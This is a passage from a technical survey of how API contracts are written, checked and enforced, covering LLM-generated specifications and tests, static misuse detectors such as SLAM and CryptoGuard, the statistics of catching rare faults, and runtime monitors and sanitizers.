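Richter and Wehrheim studied whether models can write contracts from a function's name, parameters and documentation, without seeing its code. Earlier work had asked models only for postconditions. For the largest-prime-factor function, a model had written a postcondition that the result divides n and is prime. The function met this postcondition on all the benchmark's tests, but CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break an assertion, falsely reported a bug at n = 1, because the function isn't specified for that input.

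To measure this problem, the researchers defined what makes a contract sound. Let f be the correct function, and let Pre and Post be the contract's two conditions. The contract is sound if:

```
for every input x:         Pre(x) implies that x is a valid input
for every valid input x:   Pre(x) implies Post(x, f(x))
```

The first line means that the precondition excludes every input the function's author meant to exclude. The second means that a correct program always passes the check. If both hold, any violation a tool finds is a real bug. A postcondition alone is equivalent to a contract whose precondition is always true, so it fails the first line if the function has any invalid inputs.

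Three models wrote ten contracts for each of 164 short Python tasks. On average, 66.7 to 81.1 percent of a model's full contracts were sound, compared with 11.5 to 13.4 percent of its postconditions alone. (The paper's text gives 13.0 as the top of the second range, but its results for GPT-4o are slightly higher.) Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem because they used only valid inputs, and between 59 and 87 percent of the postconditions passed them.

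Most of the gap in soundness came from what the postconditions left out. When the researchers added the correct precondition to both kinds of contract, the gap shrank to about ten percentage points. The low scores therefore don't mean that the postconditions themselves were bad.

CrossHair can't always prove that a contract is sound, so the study counted one as sound if the tool found no counterexample within 60 seconds. A sound contract may still be useless. If no input satisfies its precondition, it never raises a false alarm or finds a bug. The study therefore also tested whether the contracts exposed faulty versions of each function. In ten attempts, the models produced a sound contract that caught every faulty version for 58 to 69 of the 164 tasks.

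The preconditions also helped with real mistakes. Of 31 bugs from programming exercises, CrossHair found 14 with each model's full contracts but only 3 to 5 with postconditions alone. One exercise was to convert a time on a 24-hour clock into the angles of a clock's hands. With the full contract, CrossHair found the bug, which appeared at 12:00:00, but with the postcondition alone, it reported a failure for the invalid time −1:−1:−1.

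### Training models to write contracts

In *Better Specifications, Better Code*, Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to write contracts. They used 2,056 programming tasks paired with contracts that GPT-4o-mini wrote and two of the researchers reviewed. Each trained model then wrote a contract for each new task, checked it and repaired it if necessary. The original version of the same model wrote the program with the contract in its prompt.

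This raised the share of 1,007 contest problems solved by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 15 to 20 percent. Contracts from the untrained models added at most one point. The gains are small, probably because many of the contracts were still wrong. Reviewers judged only 176 of the weakest contract writer's 1,007 final contracts correct, and 426 of the best writer's. Programs based on correct contracts passed 25 to 36 percent of the time, compared with at most 19 percent for any category of defective contract. Part of this difference probably arises because easier tasks lead to both better contracts and better programs.

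Contest problems also state their requirements fairly completely and need few library calls. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether such training would help a model recover an API condition that its prompt doesn't mention.

### When the code and the rule share a mistake

If the same model writes both the code and the rule, it may misread the documentation in the same way twice. Suppose it overlooks the words "not a prime" in the documentation for `largest_prime_factor(n)`. It writes a program that calls `largest_prime_factor(7)`, and it writes a check that n is greater than 1. The check passes, the program gets a wrong answer, and the developer has more confidence in the code than before.

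A rule can also repeat mistakes in the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the requirements for contest problems and human-written programs, 903 of them faulty. Without knowing which programs were faulty, the models wrote specifications, and the tool Frama-C tried to prove that each program met its specification. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that the researchers could classify as matching the requirement.

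Across the three models, Frama-C accepted a faulty program in 185 of 2,709 cases. In 111 of these, the specification described the faulty code's behavior instead of the required behavior. In the other 74, the specification was too weak to expose the fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a similar result for tests, which detected 25 percent of faults in general but about 14 percent when a model had generated them from the faulty code.

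With GPT-5.5's specifications, Frama-C accepted 25 percent of the correct programs and 4 percent of the faulty ones, so a successful proof was still useful evidence that a program was correct. A failed proof was much weaker evidence of a fault, because three quarters of the correct programs also failed.

Hiding the code from the model that writes the rule makes correct programs harder to prove. When GPT-5.5 saw only the requirement and the function's signature, Frama-C could prove just 10 percent of the correct programs, because a proof needs details about loops and memory. Wang and colleagues also had the models work out the conditions from the requirement alone before reading the code. Across the three models, this raised the number of successful specifications for faulty programs only from 676 to 680.

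Hiding the code also doesn't prevent two readers from misunderstanding the same sentence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently implemented one specification and their programs often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, coding agents wrote 48 programs, using various models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification.

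Using different models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. This achieved 43 to 44 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently, and less than 30 percent when all the solutions came from one model. Both studies compared programs with other programs, but a model writing a rule also has to interpret the same text, so a rule from a different model would probably catch some misreadings and miss many others.

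Asking a model to review its own rules is less promising. In the study by Gidey and colleagues, reviewers found defects in 481 of the 1,007 contracts that the best model first wrote. The model flagged 507 contracts as defective and was right about 296, a precision of 58 percent, compared with 48 percent for flagging at random. Before the repairs, 526 contracts were sound, but a separate manual review afterward classed only 426 as correct. The two reviews may have applied different standards. The model did solve six more problems with the repaired contracts, but there is no sign that the contracts themselves improved.

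Evidence from outside the model is more useful. GPTAid gets it by running the library, which does not depend on how anyone reads the documentation. Its precision rose from 12 to 79 percent, the clearest result in favour of any of these designs. Tests from a separate source can also provide such evidence. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), a verifier accepted some programs against postconditions that a model had written, but separate test assertions then showed that the postconditions were wrong or too weak.

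A person can also approve each rule, but people are not good at judging rules written as formulas. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a function and a postcondition and asked whether the postcondition was right. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct postconditions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in English did not help overall.

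The most deceptive postcondition was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this postcondition noticed that it was wrong. It rejected the correct result [1] for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], because it required the 1 to appear twice. Someone who saw that example would probably have spotted the mistake at once.

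TiCoder, the system in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), asks people about examples of this kind. It generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that this raised the share of AI-written code that developers judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. The study had only 15 participants, and they were judging code, not rules about an API. But the method suits preconditions well, because the user can answer "undefined" as well as yes or no. If TiCoder asked whether `largest_prime_factor(7)` should return 7, a user who knows the documentation would answer "undefined", which would reveal the missing precondition.

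## Static checks for misuse

Once a rule is machine-readable, a static checker can search a program for code that breaks it. The checker doesn't run the code, so it needs no test inputs, oracle or device, and it can examine paths that tests haven't covered. But it has to estimate what the program could do, and a wrong estimate leads to a false alarm or a missed violation.

### A lock with two states

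Call-order rules are well suited to static checks because a small state machine can represent them. Consider a lock, which stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at the same time. The program acquires the lock, uses the data and releases the lock. Microsoft's *SpinLock rule (wdm)* sets out a rule of this kind for drivers, the software through which an operating system controls devices. A driver must release a lock before acquiring it again, and must release all its locks before certain routines end. If we add that a driver can't release a lock it doesn't hold, the rule looks like this:

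```
             acquire
Unlocked  ------------->  Locked
          <-------------
             release

Error:  release while Unlocked
        acquire while Locked
        routine ends while Locked
```

Suppose a driver routine copies data but rejects requests that are too large. The columns on the right show the lock's state after each line.

```
                       normal request    oversized request
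acquire(lock)          Locked            Locked
if (size > limit)      Locked            Locked
    return ERROR       (skipped)         Error: ends while Locked
copy(data, size)       Locked
release(lock)          Unlocked
return OK              Unlocked
```

The programmer forgot to release the lock before the early return. A test with an oversized request would probably pass, because the routine correctly returns ERROR. The failure comes when a later call tries to acquire the lock and waits forever. A checker that follows both branches finds the missing release without that later call.

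### Ruling out impossible paths

Following every branch can also cause false alarms. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* is a retrospective by the developers of SLAM, Microsoft's engine for checking such rules. Its main example works roughly like this:

```
if (x > 0) acquire(lock)
copy(data)
if (x > 0) release(lock)
```

The code is correct because x doesn't change in between, so either both calls run or neither does. But a checker that ignores x sees a path that skips the first call and makes the second, releasing a lock that the driver doesn't hold. SLAM eliminates such paths in a loop:

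1. It reduces the program to a simpler one with the same branches and calls, which keeps track only of whether the driver holds the lock. A condition such as x > 0 becomes a free choice.
2. It searches every path of the simpler program for an error. If there is none, the real program keeps the rule, because the simpler program can do everything the real one can.
3. If there is an error path, SLAM works out whether any input could make the real program take it. In the example, x would have to be both positive and not positive, so no input could.
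4. It adds the condition that ruled out the path, x > 0, to the facts it tracks, and returns to step 2.

The second search finds no error, which proves that the code keeps the rule. If step 3 finds a possible input, SLAM reports a bug and the path to it. The loop can in theory go on forever, but it reached a definite answer more than 96 percent of the time on large classes of drivers.

### Static Driver Verifier

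Microsoft built Static Driver Verifier (SDV) by combining SLAM with rules for the Windows driver API. Drivers were a good target. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova et al., 2006) reported that driver bugs caused 85 percent of Windows XP crashes and attributed some of these bugs to the API's complex rules. Many drivers also use the same API, so each rule applies to many drivers.

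During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran Static Driver Verifier (SDV) on drivers after all its other tools, and SDV still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Of the defects it reported, about 90 percent were real in drivers based on an older Windows API and 98 percent were real in drivers based on a newer one. Checking 100 drivers against 80 rules took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine.

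These results took a lot of work besides building the engine. A driver is not a complete program, since Windows calls its routines and it calls Windows functions. The team therefore had to write simplified versions of those functions for SLAM to analyse. The rules also needed debugging, and a senior manager remarked, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." After the team drew up guidelines, engineers and interns with no experience in formal verification wrote or revised about 150 of the more than 210 rules in the 2009 version. The team wrote the rules for the newer API while its designers were still working on it, and the designers tried to change the API when a rule was awkward to express.

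SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, and it analysed only one thread at a time. Its rules follow function calls and returns. They would miss the microcontroller firmware that sets a serial port's speed without switching on the port's clock, because the faulty line is an assignment, not a call.

Microsoft has since retired SDV and, according to its *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, now concentrates on CodeQL, the tool that GPTAid used to search applications for violations. CodeQL works on more kinds of driver project and lets developers write their own queries, but it can't read SDV's rules, so someone has to rewrite any rule still needed. Drivers submitted for Windows certification must be checked with CodeQL, and their developers must fix any violation that Microsoft's *CodeQL and the Static Tools Logo Test* classes as "Must-Fix".

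### Rules for cryptography

Order is only part of most cryptographic contracts, which also restrict the values a program may pass. Krüger, Späth and colleagues (2017), in *CrySL*, designed a language in which cryptography experts can write down both kinds of condition for a Java class. Their tool CogniCrypt turns the rules into a static analysis. This is part of their rule for PBEKeySpec, a class that holds a password and the settings for turning it into a key:

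```
EVENTS     c1: PBEKeySpec(pw, salt, it, keylength)
           cP: clearPassword()
FORBIDDEN  PBEKeySpec(char[]) => c1
ORDER      c1, cP
```

The ORDER line is a small state machine, in which the program creates the object and later clears the password from it. The FORBIDDEN line rejects this call:

```
new PBEKeySpec(password)
```

Java accepts the call because the class has a constructor that takes only a password. But that constructor leaves out the salt, and Java's default implementation doesn't add one. The arrow in the rule points the developer to the constructor that takes a salt.

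Other rules restrict values or connect several classes. For instance, a program that generates a key for the AES cipher must choose a length of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and the rule for encryption requires a correctly generated key. But the printed rule for PBEKeySpec sets no minimum for `it`, the number of rounds, so it would accept a program with 100 rounds as well as one with 100,000.

CogniCrypt found at least one misuse in 96 percent of 10,001 Android apps. *Supporting Error Chains in Static Analysis for Precise Evaluation Results* (2024) describes CogniCrypt's approach as an allow-list, in which the rules define secure use and the tool reports everything else. This approach can catch a mistake that nobody has seen before, but it will also reject a sound new algorithm until someone updates the rules.

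### Tracing a key to its source

CryptoGuard, the detector that Lu and colleagues compared with their manual review, looks for specific faults instead. Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *CryptoGuard*, explain how it finds a key that is written into the program. The tool starts at the call that uses the key and works backward through every statement that could have influenced it, a technique called backward slicing. In one of their examples, the trail leads to a function like this:

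```
getKey("pass.key")

String getKey(String src) {
    String key = Context.getProperty(src);
    if (key == null) key = "defaultkey";
    return key;
}
```

Two constants influence the result. The string "defaultkey" is a real violation, because anyone who reads the program knows the key it uses when the setting is missing. But "pass.key" is only the setting's name, so reporting it would be a false alarm. CryptoGuard filters out common patterns of this kind, along with constants such as array indices. For eight of its rules, this removed 76 percent of the alerts in Apache projects and 80 percent in Android apps.

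A manual review of all 1,295 remaining alerts from 46 Apache projects confirmed 1,277, a precision of 98.6 percent. Recall on these projects is unknown because nobody knows how many misuses they contain.

The team built CryptoAPI-Bench, a benchmark of 112 small test cases, to measure recall. *Industrial Experience of Finding Cryptographic Vulnerabilities in Large-scale Codebases* (2020) reports that a similar detector, built on Oracle's Parfait analyser, had an overall recall of 98.4 percent and precision of 86.6 percent. All of its false alarms came from cases that depend on which execution paths are possible, like the false alarm about x > 0 that SLAM had to rule out. Without those cases, its precision was 100 percent. The recall figure covers only the known kinds of misuse in the benchmark, and we can't tell from it how many kinds the benchmark lacks.

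### Treating rare usage as wrong

Anomaly detectors need no expert rules because they mine their own from code that already uses the library.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*, Amann, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) tested four such detectors for Java in three experiments. In one, they ran the detectors on five projects and reviewed up to 20 of the highest-ranked reports from each run. Only 17 of the 230 reports they reviewed were real misuses. Another experiment measured how many of 64 known misuses each detector could find under ideal conditions, with 50 copies of the correct usage to learn from. The last measured how many of 53 misuses each detector could find when it learned only from the project's own code.

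| Detector | Precision of top reports | Recall with correct examples supplied | Recall on the project alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADET | 10.3% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| GROUMINER | 0% | 48.4% | 0% |
| DMMC | 9.9% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| TIKANGA | 11.4% | 20.3% | 13.2% |

Even the last column overstates how well the detectors perform, because 14 of its 53 misuses are ones they had found in the precision experiment. The other 39 came from bug reports. The four detectors together found two of these, which DMMC ranked 309th and 613th in its lists.

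The researchers also worked out what had caused the 213 false alarms.

| Cause | False alarms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual but valid code | 73 | Reading only the key of a map entry, where most code also reads the value |
| Imprecise analysis | 51 | The "missing" call is in a helper method |
| A valid alternative | 41 | Checking that a list isn't empty instead of asking its iterator for a next element |
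| Code inside a class that implements or wraps the API | 26 | A collection calls its own `add` method |
| Related objects | 14 | Two lists always have the same length, and the code checks only one |
| Other | 8 | A bug in the detector |

More than half of these alarms, those in the first and third rows, come from treating frequency as a substitute for the contract, so better program analysis would not remove them.

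All the real misuses in the precision experiment were missing checks before a program takes an element from a collection. In Java, when such a mistake causes trouble, it usually raises an exception, so it is not silent. The four detectors are poorly equipped to find silent misuses because none of them recorded the arguments of a call. They could not distinguish a cipher set to decrypt from one set to encrypt, or 100 rounds of key derivation from 100,000.

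### Later detectors

Later detectors have better reported results on MUBench, the collection of misuses that Amann and colleagues used. *AFGNN* (Pirapuraj, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) compares its detector with the published results of MuDetect, KGAMD, GraphiMuse and a 2024 detector by Li, Zhang and colleagues. AFGNN turns each use of an API into a graph of its data flow, conditions and call order. A small neural network converts the graph into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar uses. In the version below, AFGNN flags a use as a potential misuse if its cluster holds less than 30 percent of the examples for that API.

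The F1 score in the last column combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuDetect | 33.0% | 42.2% | 37.0% |
| KGAMD | 60.0% | 28.5% | 38.6% |
| GraphiMuse | 42.0% | 54.5% | 47.4% |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues' detector | 72.2% | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| AFGNN | 52.2% | 86.2% | 65.0% |

AFGNN's F1 score is slightly lower than a program would get by reporting every example as a misuse. The test set contained 162 correct uses and 162 misuses, so such a program would have a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 score of 66.7 percent. AFGNN classified 53.4 percent of the examples correctly, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

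The published figures imply that AFGNN flagged 86 percent of the misuses but also about 79 percent of the correct uses. At those rates, in a project where one use in 20 is a misuse, about 5 percent of the flagged uses would be misuses. AFGNN did somewhat better with a stricter threshold of 10 percent, classifying 58.4 percent of examples correctly. The researchers chose the threshold using the same test data, which tends to make results look better than they would on new code.

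The two most precise detectors, KGAMD and the one by Li, Zhang and colleagues, both take their rules from documentation. This is only weak evidence that documentation improves precision, because GraphiMuse also takes rules from documentation and is less precise, and the detectors may have been tested under different conditions.

A language model can also check the code directly. LLMAPIDet gave ChatGPT a few examples and asked it to find misuses of the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch. According to Pirapuraj and colleagues, it found 48 of 291 misuses, or 16 percent. ChatGPT has improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do. Pirapuraj and colleagues left large models out of their comparison because of the computing they require.

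### Generated cryptographic code in Rust

Most of these detectors were designed for human-written code. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested two on generated code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder wrote 240 encryption programs in Rust, which has a strict compiler, and only 56 compiled. The researchers checked those 56 with CodeQL's extended set of security queries for Rust and a detector of their own.

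The most important condition in this kind of encryption concerns the nonce, a number that the program must use only once with each key. If a program reuses a nonce, an attacker may be able to learn about the messages and forge new ones. Rust's compiler checks the length of the nonce but not whether the program has used it before. One generated program did roughly this:

```
nonce  = generate_nonce()             Fresh
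first  = encrypt(nonce, message)      Used
second = encrypt(nonce, message2)     Error
```

The contract is another small state machine, in which each encryption uses up the nonce. If a program encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, it still runs normally and both messages decrypt correctly, so an ordinary test would pass.

CodeQL did not flag this program or another with a hard-coded key. Its only two reports were false alarms about an array that is initialized to zeros and filled with random bytes on the next line. The purpose-built detector found both serious faults and raised no false alarms.

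Elsayed and colleagues also report that their detector found vulnerabilities in 32 of the 56 programs, or 57 percent. All 32 had the same medium-severity problem: they stop instead of handling the error when a cryptographic operation fails. An attacker could use this to crash a service, but a crash is not silent. Only the two serious misuses, found in 3.6 percent of the programs, were silent.

The comparison also favours the purpose-built detector because the researchers wrote its rules for faults they expected and improved them during testing. An earlier version had missed the hard-coded key. The detector found 14 of 18 misuses translated from CryptoAPI-Bench into Rust, a recall of 78 percent. CodeQL probably failed as much because of its queries as because of its engine, since it did well on C applications when GPTAid supplied the rules. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that custom queries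 might have helped.

### The patchwork problem

Generated code can also break conditions specific to one project rather than to a library. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) uses "patchwork problem" for changes that look correct in isolation but don't fit the rest of the repository. For example, a change might read a configuration setting that the project never defines, or use a field name that differs from the one in another file.

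One checker builds graphs of a project's imports, calls, settings and data formats, and looks for inconsistencies between them. It found 67 failures in 42 of the 336 changes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made to ten open-source projects. Type checkers caught two of these failures, and the project tests, security scanners and simple text searches caught none.

The researchers confirmed 20 of the 67 failures by hand. For the other 47, they relied on repeatedly adjusting the checker to remove patterns of false alarms, which is weaker evidence that those reports are correct. Not all 65 are silent failures. In Python, reading an undefined setting in the way the checker looks for will crash the program when that line runs. In TypeScript, the same mistake produces `undefined`, and the program may keep running.

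Mothukuri and Parizi then ran the checker on 43 public repositories of AI-generated code and got 1,152 reports in 35 of them. The largest group, 474 reports, concerned imported packages that were missing from the project's list of dependencies. Some of these may be false alarms, because the checker treats a Python package's import name as its registry name, and the two can differ. For instance, programs import the package registered as PyYAML under the name `yaml`.

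One part of the checker relies on majority usage. It groups the web addresses that a program serves. If at least 90 percent of a group share an access check, the tool reports any address in the group that can change data but lacks the check. This would catch a dangerous mistake, but it found nothing in the 336 changes or the 43 repositories. According to the paper, most of the public projects apply access checks to the whole program at once, which leaves no pattern to compare.

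The threshold is another likely reason. The checker considers groups of four or more addresses, but if one address in a group of four lacks the check, only 75 percent have it. A single omission can trigger a report only in a group of at least ten.

### When most public code is generated

Anomaly detection depends on most code using an API correctly. Krüger and colleagues rejected it for cryptography because most human-written code already used cryptographic APIs insecurely. Generated code could create the same problem for other APIs, but this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested.

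Suppose 1,000 human-written programs call a function, and 900 of them make a required check first. A detector can correctly report the other 100 as misuses. If we add 2,000 programs from a model that makes the check only 20 percent of the time, the collection has 1,300 programs with the check and 1,700 without it. A detector that follows the majority would then report the 1,300 programs with the check as misuses. One with AFGNN's 30 percent threshold would report neither group, assuming it put each in a single cluster.

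Llama's results on Java security functions showed that such a high error rate is realistic for some APIs. But both models in that study made no mistakes with some other functions, so generated code could also strengthen a correct majority. The danger is probably greatest for conditions stated only in prose, because models have few chances to learn them from errors.

Frequency also becomes weaker evidence when one model has written many of the examples. If 2,000 programmers independently make the same check, they probably have a reason, but one model's programs may all repeat a single habit. Counting those programs separately exaggerates the support for that habit.

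Pirapuraj and colleagues note that when an API's rules change, a detector like theirs continues to learn the outdated usage until enough new code replaces it. Learning only from code that predates AI models therefore doesn't help with an API that has changed since, and newer code may come largely from the models whose work the detector is supposed to check.

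## What tests and runtime checks can see

Running a program avoids much of the guesswork of static analysis, which has to work out whether a path is possible and where a value could have come from. A run takes a particular path with particular values, so it gives evidence only about that path and those values.

### The odds of triggering a rare fault

Suppose a violation causes a visible failure for a share p of the inputs a program receives in use. If a tester picks one of those inputs at random, the test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tester picks n inputs independently, all the tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one failure is

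1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on each call, a suite of 500 tests that each make one call has a 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, chance of triggering it. In a service that handles a million calls a day, the same fault would occur about 100 times a day. A tester would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of catching it.

The same formula gives an upper bound on p when all n tests pass. At 95 percent confidence, the bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Even after 500 passes, p could be as high as 0.6 percent, or about 6,000 failures a day at a million calls a day.

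The calculation holds only if a test fails whenever the output is wrong. If the assertions catch only a share d of wrong outputs, the probability of catching the fault falls to 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. In Baral and Offutt's preliminary study, d was about 0.7, which would reduce the 4.9 percent to 3.4 percent.

### Why real tests are not random draws

People and agents choose test inputs deliberately, so a tester who suspects that two memory areas might overlap can write a single test for it instead of 30,000 random ones. But most tests use small, tidy, valid inputs. If inputs of that kind don't trigger the fault, adding more of them won't help. Sarkar's faulty softmax kernel, for instance, passed every test with regular sizes.

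Tests also share an environment. Suppose a C library copies memory backward on 20 percent of users' processors, and a developer runs 500 tests of an overlapping `memcpy` on one machine. The chance that any of the tests runs on an affected processor is 20 percent, because all 500 run on the same processor. If each test ran on an independently chosen user's machine, at least one would almost certainly run on an affected processor. Running more tests on the current version of the library also can't show what the next version will do.

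Engineers who look for defective chips have a similar problem. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that GPUs that pass general stress tests often compute wrong results on specific training data. The diagnosis system it describes, which ByteDance uses, therefore replays the exact workload and data that caused the trouble.

### Tests that share the code's mistake

If a test expects the same wrong result that the code produces, d is zero and the number of tests makes no difference. This is a particular risk when an agent writes the code before the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this risk in *On the risk of coding before testing*.

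In one study, researchers had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt the Python problems in three benchmarks ten times each. They kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers, dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each problem. The models then wrote tests both in a conversation that continued from the faulty program, as in an ordinary coding-agent session, and in a new conversation that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

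Tests written from the description alone detected 25 percent of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 percent. For all five models, the detection rate was 8 to 18 percentage points higher without the code. Line coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, averaged more than 95 percent for every model in both cases, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no warning.

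The tests seem to have gone wrong in their assertions. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less often than the other tests but detected it more often. Asking a model to check its own tests didn't solve the problem either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests that way but found fewer faults than it did from the description alone. When a model could already see the code, adding the task description raised detection by only 1.9 points on average.

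Both rates would probably be higher for ordinary faults, since the researchers selected difficult ones. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also kept only the hardest faults and reports a ceiling of about 30 percent, even with inputs that triggered the fault and an explicit description of the intended behaviour. The 25 percent rate shows that writing tests first is only a partial remedy.

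A wrong test can also make a fault harder to remove. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* planted small faults in 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model given the old code and the faulty new code then wrote tests for the change. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent did the reverse and so revealed the fault.

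A developer who later corrects such a fault will see a test fail, and may think the correction broke something. Between 83 and 91 percent of the fault-preserving tests still behaved this way after several later changes to the project. The model was not told the purpose of each change, so an agent given that information might do better. But the 1.9-point gain in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues suggests that any improvement could be small.

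### Security faults behind passing tests

Security conditions are especially easy to miss because a program can work correctly in normal use and still be vulnerable to attack. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined this in seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents attempted 150 Python tasks that involved either writing a secure version of insecure code or repairing a known vulnerability, and this produced 1,030 usable results.

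The researchers first checked that each program parsed, that its imports worked and that it passed the available tests. They then ran a static security checker and a scoring program that looked for dangerous combinations, such as user input reaching a system command. The two tools flagged 252 of the programs that had passed the first checks, and manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures. In 82 of the 170, the agent had left out a necessary protection, in 52 it had introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 its protection was incomplete.

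In one task, a program built a shell command from outside input, which lets an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the shell call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. The calculation with p is too optimistic for a fault like this, since an attacker looks for an input that works instead of picking inputs at random.

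The 170 confirmed cases are 16.5 percent of the results, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents fail silently. The researchers chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular failures, and the model dates from 2024. Four of the agent systems divided the work among several roles. At least 87 of their 115 silent failures got past a reviewer role played by GPT-4o-mini. We can't tell from this how often such reviewers succeed, because the 170 cases don't include programs that a reviewer corrected.

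### Testing the condition itself

A runtime check tests whether the program keeps the contract while it runs, so it can report a violation even if the output happens to be right. The simplest kind is an assertion just before the call. For `memcpy` it would look like this, with `distance` standing for the number of bytes between the two addresses:

```
assert(distance(dst, src) >= n)
memcpy(dst, src, n)
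```

With the ten-character string, the assertion stops the program whether the library copies forward or backward.

An assertion that checks the condition can make random tests more likely to find a violation. Let v be the share of inputs for which the program breaks the condition, and let p be the share for which the violation causes a failure, so v is at least as large as p. With the assertion, the chance of finding the violation in n random tests is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. If v is 1 in 100 and p is 1 in 10,000, then 500 tests have a 99.3 percent chance of finding the violation with the assertion and a 4.9 percent chance without it. Before the library changed, the Flash plug-in broke the condition on some inputs (v > 0), but this never caused a failure (p = 0).

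Some conditions take too long to check with assertions. Binary search, for instance, requires a sorted list and may silently return a wrong position if the list is unsorted. Searching a million items takes about 20 comparisons, but checking that they are in order takes 999,999. Developers can also switch assertions off in the final program, and C and Python both have a standard option for this.

### Monitors for call order

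An assertion at one line can't easily check what happened earlier. A monitor can, because it follows the relevant calls through a state machine like the one for locks. PyMOP, a monitoring system for Python by Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025), *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, includes this rule:

```
        access(f)              open(f)
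Start ------------>  Checked ------------>  Violation
```

The function `os.access` checks whether a user may read a file. Python's documentation warns against calling it before `open`, because an attacker can replace the file between the two calls. Ordinary tests pass because nobody replaces the file while they run. A runtime monitor can detect the pattern from the order of the calls alone, and one found it in mycli, a popular database client that read a password this way. The developers accepted a fix that opens the file directly and handles any error.

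The monitor also has to track which file each call concerns. Suppose a program calls `access(B)`, `open(A)`, `access(B)` and `access(A)`. If the monitor ignored file names, it would raise a false alarm because `access(B)` is followed by `open(A)`. PyMOP therefore separates the calls by file. The sequence is `open`, `access` for A and `access`, `access` for B, so neither breaks the rule.

Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016), in *How Good are the Specs?*, used a similar system, JavaMOP, to monitor the tests of 200 open-source Java projects. Their later paper, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, reports fuller results and a repeat of the study. They included only projects whose tests all passed, both with and without monitoring, so none of the violations they found had caused a test to fail. They reported 95 bugs to developers, who had accepted or fixed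 76 by the time of the later paper.

One bug was in TestNG, a widely used testing tool. Its code looped over a list that several threads could share, without first taking the lock that Java's documentation requires. The loop goes wrong only if another thread changes the list at the wrong moment. The monitor reported the bug without such a change occurring, because it checked whether the looping thread held the lock.

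### Sanitizers and validation layers

Sanitizers check general rules about memory, so nobody has to write a rule for each API. AddressSanitizer has the compiler insert a check before memory accesses and places forbidden zones around arrays, so that a read just past the end causes an error. It also replaces `memcpy` with a version that reports overlapping areas, as Valgrind does. But compilers often turn a short copy into a few direct instructions, which leaves Valgrind no call to intercept. GPU sanitizers also miss some errors, as the racing kernels showed.

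The specification for Vulkan, an API for programming graphics processors, lists conditions that each call must meet. Vulkan drivers do very little error checking, for the sake of speed, but during development a programmer can switch on validation layers, which sit between the program and the driver and check calls against these conditions. One condition, which closely resembles the rule for `memcpy`, is that the source and destination regions must not overlap in memory when a program copies data between two buffers. The layers also track the state of objects, so they can report a program that destroys a buffer while the GPU is still using it. Programmers usually switch the layers off in the released version.

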